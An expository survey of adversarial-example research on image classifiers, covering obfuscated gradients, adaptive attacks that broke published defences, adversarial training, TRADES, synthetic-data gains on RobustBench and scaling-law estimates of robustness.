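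Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, in all three norms. They counted an attack as successful however much it changed the image, so the size of the change is more informative than the success rate. For a random target on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ₂ change was 0.33 on the ordinary network and 0.60 on the distilled one. On MNIST, the averages were 1.76 and 2.2. Distillation therefore made attacks somewhat harder, but much less so than one would expect from the earlier success rate of 0.5%.

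### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine uncertified defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks. They focused on gradient masking caused by a defence's design, which they call obfuscated gradients, rather than misleading gradients that a network learns during training. They found three forms of obfuscated gradients and designed an attack for each.

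A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defence is not smooth. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, so the slope is zero. The matching attack is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA):

1. Run the image through the real defence, including the troublesome step, and compute the loss.
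2. On the way back, replace the troublesome step with a smooth function that gives similar values.
3. Use the resulting slopes in an ordinary attack such as PGD.

The smooth substitute's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on the forward pass as well as the backward pass worked much worse, or not at all. Many defences clean the image before classifying it, for example by JPEG compression. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing.

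Thermometer encoding had a claimed robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced it to zero. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the claimed accuracy was 80%, and BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. This is probably because the network had trained only on examples from a weak attack that did not work well against the encoding.

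Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices. One defence enlarges an ImageNet picture by a random amount and then pads it at a random position. A change that works for one size and position may fail for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k random draws t₁, …, tₖ:

slope used = (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(θ, tⱼ(x), y)

The designers' strongest attack had reduced accuracy to 32.8%. EOT reduced it to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, but an attack that averaged ten gradients per step defeated it.

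Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop, because the backward pass multiplies many slopes together. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short code z into a picture. It searches for the code whose picture is closest to the input and classifies that picture instead. The attack suited to this defence is reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches over z directly and considers only pictures that the generator can produce. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass such a picture on unchanged, so the attacker needs slopes through only one pass of the generator and can ignore the search loop.

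Athalye and colleagues found adversarial pictures of this kind for every digit they tried. These pictures did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search shifted them and spoiled the attack. BPDA was more effective, reducing Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%. It also beat PixelDefend, a similar defence that replaces the input with a more probable picture nearby, cutting its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Reparameterisation showed that the principle behind Defense-GAN was unsound, but in practice the attacks on this third group relied mostly on BPDA.

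| Defence | Form of masking | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG and others) | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
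| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report that they circumvented six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. (One of the six, local intrinsic dimensionality, is a detection method that its designers did not intend as a defence.) The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held. The nine were all the eligible papers at one conference, so the failure rate is not a result of picking easy targets.

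### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that should make a reader suspect masking. They differ in how much they prove.

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker is free to ignore the gradients and use the black-box method, so the white-box figure overstates robustness by at least the difference.
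- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients found none. Each example settles the matter for its own image.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate. A flat stretch in the curve is possible in principle, which makes this sign suggestive only.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. This is conclusive, because such an attacker could replace the whole picture.

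These findings are about the attack, so they show that a published figure is too high, or probably too high, but not what the correct figure is. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence can pass all five checks and still mask gradients.

Some warning signs were visible in the original papers. In the evaluation of thermometer encoding, adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Another defence, a generative classifier for MNIST, kept some of its accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so a deterministic classifier cannot be right about more than one of the ten classes.

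Gradient masking also occurs in more conventional defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites work by Li and colleagues that found it in TRADES, a standard variant of adversarial training, under some training settings. The review also cites Guo and colleagues, who describe "imbalanced" gradients, where one part of the attacker's loss dominates the other. Their attack, which corrects for this, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

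### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

Researchers took the lesson of 2018 seriously. The share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and circumvented all thirteen. They report every defence they originally selected, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked. (Those of the thirteenth did not reply.)

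The k-winners-take-all defence is the clearest case of hiding the gradient, since its designers set out to make gradients useless. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so a slight change to the picture alters which signals it keeps and makes the class scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted these scores along a random direction and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of at most 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient is correct within each plateau but gives no information about the scores beyond its edge.

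The attack on k-winners-take-all smoothed over the plateaus by averaging, at each of 100 steps, the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it reduced the plain network's accuracy from the 13.1% its designers had claimed to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. An adversarially trained network without the k-winners-take-all layers would have kept much more accuracy, so adding them had undone the benefit of adversarial training.

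The k-winners-take-all network listed on RobustBench has a best known accuracy of 7.40% rather than 0.16% because it is a different network. The averaging attack might lower the 7.40% further.

Other defences failed for more mundane reasons. One, based on error-correcting codes, passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). Mathematically, this leaves y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and removing it let attacks succeed. The generative classifier mentioned above combined three networks, four scoring terms and a lot of randomness. Tramèr and colleagues found that it mislabelled an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until it made a mistake. Taking more random samples per image would fix this, but each classification would need more computation.

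Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technique to attack any of the thirteen defences. The designers had usually tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it. Some had optimised a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed the adversarial examples. Others had added terms to the attack's loss for every component of a complicated defence, when breaking one component was enough. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

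Tramèr and colleagues were testing whether the original evaluations supported the claims made for the thirteen defences, and they allow that some versions might improve robustness. Most of the defences, however, added nothing to a baseline network.

### Purification with diffusion models

The pattern outlasted these warnings. A review of defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Among the most prominent recent candidates is purification with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures gradually. Nie and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. It revives the idea behind PixelDefend with a far better generator:

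1. Add random noise to the incoming picture, enough to drown a small adversarial change but not the main shapes.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise over many small steps, which yields a similar picture without the attacker's pattern.
3. Give the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier.

The method needs no adversarial training, and a defender can put it in front of an existing classifier. Its random noise and long denoising loop also present an attacker with two of the obstacles from 2018. Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, which would still be close to the top of the RobustBench table.

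Stronger tests have not supported that figure. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, adapted PGD to the purifier and reduced its accuracy to roughly 50%. They also found that the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences was a weaker test of such systems than the adapted PGD. As Talluri recounts, Kassis and colleagues (2025) traced the remaining robustness to two errors in earlier evaluations: the software computed gradients through the denoising steps incorrectly, and the tests used too few random draws. Once they corrected both errors, the defence failed, even in a variant that purifies the picture several times and takes a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with another attack framework.

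### The multi-resolution ensemble

In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a network robust by feeding it a stack of copies of the image at several resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. Their defence combines predictions from several layers of the network, including the last, using a rule that stops any single layer from dominating. They reasoned that a change that fools the final layer often leaves earlier layers correct, and that it would be hard to find one pattern that fools every resolution at once.

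They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack and without adversarial training. The defence also deserved to be taken seriously because attacks on it produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which suggested that its gradients carried real information.

Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the defence later the same year and found severe gradient masking, caused by the randomness and by the rule for combining predictions. Standard adaptive techniques reduced robust accuracy to below 15% on both datasets. An attack that follows gradients can evidently miss adversarial examples even when those gradients look meaningful to a person.

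### A 2026 claim without adversarial training

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim for a network built from coupled oscillators. Each unit is a small rotating vector, and its neighbours pull it towards a common direction, which should damp disturbances that affect only a few units. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns to classify. It correctly labels 86.81% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Training took about 1/358 of the computation used to train the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

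The oscillators start from random states, so the evaluation used the randomised version of AutoAttack, which runs only the two Auto-PGD attacks, and averaged 20 gradients at each step. Habibi and colleagues added several checks for gradient masking, and some gave reassuring results. Longer PGD attacks found more adversarial examples, with accuracy falling from 79.80% to 76.10% as the number of steps rose from 10 to 100. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy only to 81.81%. It would have been a clear sign of masking if Square Attack had reduced accuracy further than the gradient attacks did.

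In a transfer test, Habibi and colleagues made adversarial examples on a separate ResNet-50 and applied them to the oscillator network. Its accuracy dropped to 70.59%, six points below the 76.63% measured under the white-box attack. Transfer attacks are usually weak, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. When one beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Habibi and colleagues concede that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further, but they still report 76.63% as their headline figure.

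The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, and probably lower, because that figure measures accuracy under the transfer attack alone, and other attacks may succeed on some of the remaining images. The network also loses its claimed 5.34-point lead over diffusion purification, a baseline listed at 71.29% that had itself failed under stronger tests.

Other results in the paper are also reasons for caution. Two training runs with identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that single features cannot follow an adversarial change. Another possibility is that the two-dimensional networks mask their gradients and the four-dimensional ones do not. Testing the two-dimensional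 networks with attacks built on the four-dimensional ones would help to decide between these explanations, because the networks share most of their design. A version with fixed starting states scored 76.81%, so the result does not depend on randomness. A tester could run the full AutoAttack on that version without averaging.

The network may still have some robustness, since an ordinary ResNet-50 kept only 0.31% accuracy under the same white-box test. But the evaluation did not include an attack designed around the oscillators, and every other defence in this section that was first tested without an attack tailored to it did much worse once somebody wrote one.

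### What adaptive testing costs

Defenders have often said that the strongest tests are impractical. The paper on random resizing called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", and PixelDefend dismissed a full attack because of the computation required and the vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues carried out both attacks. They also reject the objection in principle, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

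The point is stronger as a complaint about research practice. The attack on k-winners-take-all computed two million gradients per image, about 300 times the largest number of queries AutoAttack needed in the comparison by Scionis and colleagues. Someone also has to study the defence and devise the attack. Defenders have to show that no attack works, which is a heavier burden than finding one that does.

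Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that they "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. But the result of a hand-made attack depends on the skill of the person who makes it and the time they spend. If one defence keeps 50% accuracy after an afternoon's work and another keeps 45% after a month's, nobody can say which is stronger. Fixed tests such as AutoAttack allow a fair ranking of conventional networks but can give badly wrong results for unusual ones. The sensible compromise is to report both kinds of result, and to publish code and weights so that others can try their own attacks. When Athalye and colleagues wrote, complete source code had been released for only four of the nine defences from 2018. For all thirteen defences in the later study by Tramèr and colleagues, it was either released or supplied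 on request.

Talluri's testing framework automatically screens models for gradient masking before it runs compute-intensive attacks. He reports that it was right in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure does not measure how many cases the framework missed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a defence.

AI agents might eventually carry out adaptive attacks without human help. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well they can do this. According to Talluri's summary, the best agent broke 75% of the defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' real code. A version with a stronger language model broke 54% and 21%. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on real defences, where an agent has to cope with complex libraries and old software versions. The scores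 come from early 2025 models, and agents have become much better at programming since then, so the scores are a poor estimate of what an agent could break today. If agents become reliable at this task, a defender could run an adaptive attack as routinely as AutoAttack, and the objection about cost would be much weaker.

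## Adversarial training and its limits

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018 kept their claimed accuracy. Both used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images, and the leading networks on RobustBench still rely on it. Accuracy under attack has risen a great deal since 2018, largely because researchers found ways to supply more training images, but the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images when attacked.

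### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which Mądry and colleagues approximated with PGD, and the outer minimisation is the training. One training step on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 goes as follows:

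1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, cropping and flipping them at random.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack the images with seven steps of PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the slopes of this loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
5. Discard the attacked images. The next batch needs a fresh attack, because new weights have different weaknesses.

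Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem offers a justification. At a maximum, a slight shift in the perturbation has almost no effect on the loss, so the slopes can be calculated without accounting for that shift. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experimental evidence that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

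Adversarial training can fail if the attack in step 2 is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images at large budgets, the networks resisted that one-step attack but had no resistance to PGD, and they also did poorly on clean images. At smaller budgets, the loss is closer to linear, so a single step finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. A small network that classified MNIST digits well after ordinary training gave every image the same label when it was trained against PGD. Separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves, and the small network could not represent it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made their network's layers ten times wider.

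If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a small loss would guarantee that no permitted attack could succeed on those images. But PGD can miss the maximum, so adversarially trained networks still need independent tests such as AutoAttack.

### The cost of the attack steps

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes ten attack steps as common practice on CIFAR-10. The extra computation is easiest to count in forward passes, which are single runs of the images through the network.

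A backward pass does two jobs in each layer. It computes slopes with respect to the layer's input, which the earlier layers need, and slopes with respect to the layer's weights. Each job takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary training iteration costs 1 + 2 = 3 units. An attack changes only the image, so it can skip the slopes for the weights, and each attack step costs 1 + 1 = 2 units. Ten steps cost 20 units, and training on the resulting images costs the usual 3:

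(10 × 2 + 3) / 3 ≈ 7.7 times the cost of ordinary training

With the seven steps of Mądry and colleagues, the factor is about 5.7.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its loss has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

−log p_y(x) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

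Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image, which rewards accuracy. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. It penalises changes in the network's output under attack, whether or not its prediction was correct. The constant β sets the weight of this second term.

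Consider two networks and an image with two possible classes. Network A gives the correct class 90% on the clean image and 60% under attack, while network B gives it 70% and 60%. The loss of Mądry and colleagues depends only on the attacked image, so it is 0.51 for both. TRADES distinguishes them:

| | Clean term | KL term | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
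| Network B | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

At β = 1, A has the lower loss because it is more confident on the clean image, but at β = 5, B does because its prediction hardly changes when the image is perturbed. A large β can therefore make a network more stable but less confident on clean images.

TRADES needs slightly more computation per iteration because it also runs the clean images through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues count a total of 27 forward passes, nine times the computation of ordinary training.

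### Robust overfitting

A network overfits when it improves on its training images while getting worse on new ones. Large image classifiers can usually train for a long time without losing much clean test accuracy. However, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images eventually starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

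The simplest remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets some images aside, attacks them after each pass through the training data, and keeps the weights that classified them most accurately. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone matched the gains of almost all the newer training methods of the time, including TRADES. Their network scores 53.42% on RobustBench and TRADES scores 53.08%, which fits this finding, although their network has layers twice as wide. Some of the apparent progress in loss functions had therefore come from comparing a network stopped at the right time with an overfitted one.

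The likely cause of robust overfitting is a shortage of data. An adversarially trained network must label every input in a region around each image correctly, and with only 50,000 training images it can memorise these regions without learning features that stay reliable outside them. Consistent with this, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simple statistical model, robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input values.

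### Extra and synthetic images

If the shortage of data is the problem, more images should help. A lack of labels is only a partial obstacle, since the second TRADES term does not use them. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label a large set of extra photographs, then trained a robust network on these and CIFAR-10.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020) provides a better-controlled test of the effect, because it compares the same architecture trained with and without extra photographs. On RobustBench, the extra photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

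Later work replaced the photographs with synthetic images from diffusion models. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used up to 50 million of them. The size of the effect is clearest in an experiment by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other, on different mixtures of real and synthetic images:

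| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The first row is a weak baseline, because vision transformers easily overfit small datasets and this one was trained on the same 50,000 images a thousand times. Even so, the weak baseline alone is unlikely to explain the gain from 50% to 90%.

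Synthetic images help even though the generators themselves learned from CIFAR-10, and RobustBench lists networks trained on these images as using no extra data. The generator cannot add facts about the world that were absent from its training set, but it can produce endless plausible variations, so the classifier can no longer rely on memorisation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on 300 million synthetic images and no real ones, showing it each image once, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues used no early stopping and kept the final weights.

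The synthetic images used in adversarial training have to be of high quality. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero for a perfect match. In experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, adding images from a poor generator stopped helping far sooner than adding images from a good one.

### The CIFAR-10 record

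The table gives selected scores from RobustBench as of 2 April 2026, at ε = 8/255. (The TRADES network trained with a very slightly smaller budget, 0.031.)

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images beyond CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | none |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | none |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | photographs |
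| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | photographs |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

The networks also grew over this period, so the table does not isolate the effect of data. A rough estimate comes from the best network on the leaderboard that used neither extra photographs nor synthetic images, which scores 58.09%. Better losses, schedules and architectures therefore added about 14 points to the 2017 result, and the remaining 15.6 points came with more images and the larger networks that could make use of them.

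Wu and colleagues report that their largest vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, higher than any network in the table, with 95.76% clean accuracy. They ran the test themselves, and the network does not appear on the leaderboard, but it has no unusual components that would make AutoAttack unreliable. Its lead of 1.26 points over the best network in the table is about twice the sampling error expected for two separate test sets of 10,000 images. Both networks processed roughly 500 million images during training, but the transformer had fewer parameters (302 million against 366 million) and only 50 million distinct synthetic images, of slightly lower quality. The architecture is therefore a plausible source of the gain. Long training was also essential, since the same transformer scored 72.17% after a fifth as many passes.

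Earlier vision transformers had done much worse on CIFAR-10, where the best on the leaderboard reached 57.58%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, but the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) also mattered. Their smaller transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with the optimiser that is standard for convolutional networks, compared with 94.35% with a newer one, Lion. Lion made almost no difference to a convolutional network.

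The record holders may also not have tried some simple improvements. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the curvature of the non-linear function inside each layer. Robust accuracy peaked when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Bartoldson and colleagues used a function whose largest second derivative is only 0.5. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once and on smaller networks, so it is uncertain whether the gain would carry over to networks trained on hundreds of millions of images.

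### ImageNet

On ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is only 4/255, one or two attack steps can sometimes suffice for training. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained XCiT transformers mostly with one-step attacks. Their largest network scored higher than the medium-sized one under ten-step PGD (52.22% against 51.50%) but lower under AutoAttack (43.78% against 45.24%). This suggests that one-step training caused gradient masking in the largest network. Training it with a second attack step raised its AutoAttack score to 47.60%.

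Another transformer, Swin-B, reached 47.42% robust accuracy and 75.05% clean accuracy, as Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in their software toolkit paper, *EasyRobust*. Both results date from 2022. More data and larger networks have since raised robust accuracy on ImageNet too, well above these figures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large vision transformer, trained on a web dataset of about a billion images, that reached about 71%, beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points.

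### A scaling law for robustness

How far can this continue? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer the question with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came in seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. For a network with N parameters and D training images, their main formula is

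L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

where B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

L is the TRADES loss on test images with β = 5. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which usually leaves about one point more than AutoAttack does:

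accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The record network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are

0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695

which corresponds to about 74% accuracy, close to the measured 73.71%. Only 0.134 of this loss would disappear with unlimited size and data, so the same generator could take accuracy no higher than about 84%. Going further requires better synthetic images. With a perfect generator (FID = 0), E′ falls to 0.48 and the plateau is about 90%.

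Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations (FLOPs), or 1.4 × 10²¹ for the record network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, from a small test of their own, that humans classify about 90% of the same attacked images correctly. They estimate that training a network to match this would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times as much computation as the record network needed, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

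### What the extrapolation supports

The formula works well near the data it was fitted to. It predicted the losses for two sets of synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also implied that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for the amount of compute they had. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same amount of compute. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the original network of 267 million parameters. This is good evidence that the formula can guide the choice of network size.

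The figure of 10³⁰ is much less certain. The largest runs used to fit the curve took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by more than nine orders of magnitude. It also depends heavily on the target accuracy. At 10³⁰ operations, the formula gives an accuracy about one percentage point below the plateau, and halving the remaining gap to the plateau takes roughly 370 times as much computation. Lowering the target by one point would therefore cut the estimate to about 3 × 10²⁷. Both amounts of computation are out of reach, so nobody will match human performance on this test merely by scaling up the 2024 method.

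The height of the plateau is also uncertain. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same experiments has a remaining loss of 0.52 rather than 0.48, which corresponds to a plateau of about 87%. Both estimates also depend on a perfect generator, which nobody has, and on a straight-line conversion from loss to accuracy that holds well beyond the highest accuracy anyone has measured. The match between the predicted plateau and the human score is suggestive, but it could be partly luck, since two reasonable formulas give plateaus three points apart.

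Finally, the scaling law is based on networks of a single convolutional type, WideResNet, all trained with TRADES at a fixed β. A different architecture or training method would have its own constants and perhaps its own plateau, and the result of Wu and colleagues suggests that transformers do. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs more efficient algorithms and better architectures. They also infer from the plateau that perfect robustness is impossible. The scaling law alone cannot establish this for every method, but their test on people supports it, because some attacks within the budget change what a person sees in the image. The original label is then wrong, and no classifier could be expected to give it.

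### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on such images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or due to flaws in current methods.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) showed that a conflict between robustness and accuracy can be built into the task. Its example has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 2,500 weak features equals 0.06 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of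 the time.

If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.12, the average of the weak features moves from 0.06 on the right side of zero to 0.06 on the wrong side, and the accuracy of classifying by that average drops to 0.13%. A shift this small cannot change the strong feature's sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays at 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy holds for every possible classifier, so more training data would not remove it. In this example, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

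Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on a split of robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly but an attacker can push across a decision boundary. They gave an example in which labels alternate in stripes narrower than the attacker's reach. In this case, a classifier that is perfectly accurate on clean inputs fails on every attacked input, while one that always gives the same answer is still right half the time.

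These examples prove that a conflict is possible, but not that photographs resemble them. Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least about 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, almost seven times the usual budget. An attacker with that budget cannot turn one training image into another of a different class, so some function classifies all of them correctly and robustly. This weakens the comparison with narrow stripes, though it does not show that a network can learn such a function from the available images or that the function would work on new ones.

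The record table also supports the view that much of the observed conflict between clean and robust accuracy came from too little data. Both have risen since TRADES, by 8.8 and 20.6 points respectively. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the 2024 record network has a clean error of 6.3% and a boundary error of 20.0%, compared with 12.9% and 43.1% for the 2017 network. Wu and colleagues' transformer beats the table's undefended network on clean images, by 95.76% to 94.78%, but this is not a fair test of whether robustness lowers clean accuracy, because the undefended network is small and was trained without synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at close to 100%.

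Another reply is that the conflict comes from the definition of robustness. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues argue that the usual objective wrongly demands the same class probabilities everywhere within the budget. They propose a target that varies with the image, as the true probabilities would. The argument is reasonable, but its effect on the standard scores is small. With one million synthetic images, their large network has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 88.54% and 64.20% for an earlier network with the same architecture and number of synthetic images. The higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy look like another position on the same trade-off.

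Experiments that change only one thing show that some conflict remains even with plentiful data. Wu and colleagues varied β in TRADES while training the same transformer on 50 million synthetic images:

| β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Clean accuracy fell with each increase in β, as expected. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and above β = 3 it fell too, so a high β was a poor setting for this network. The real trade-off was between β = 2 and β = 3, where the higher value gained 0.09 points of robust accuracy but lost 0.86 points of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues had found β = 5 best for convolutional networks, so the trade-off depends on the architecture.

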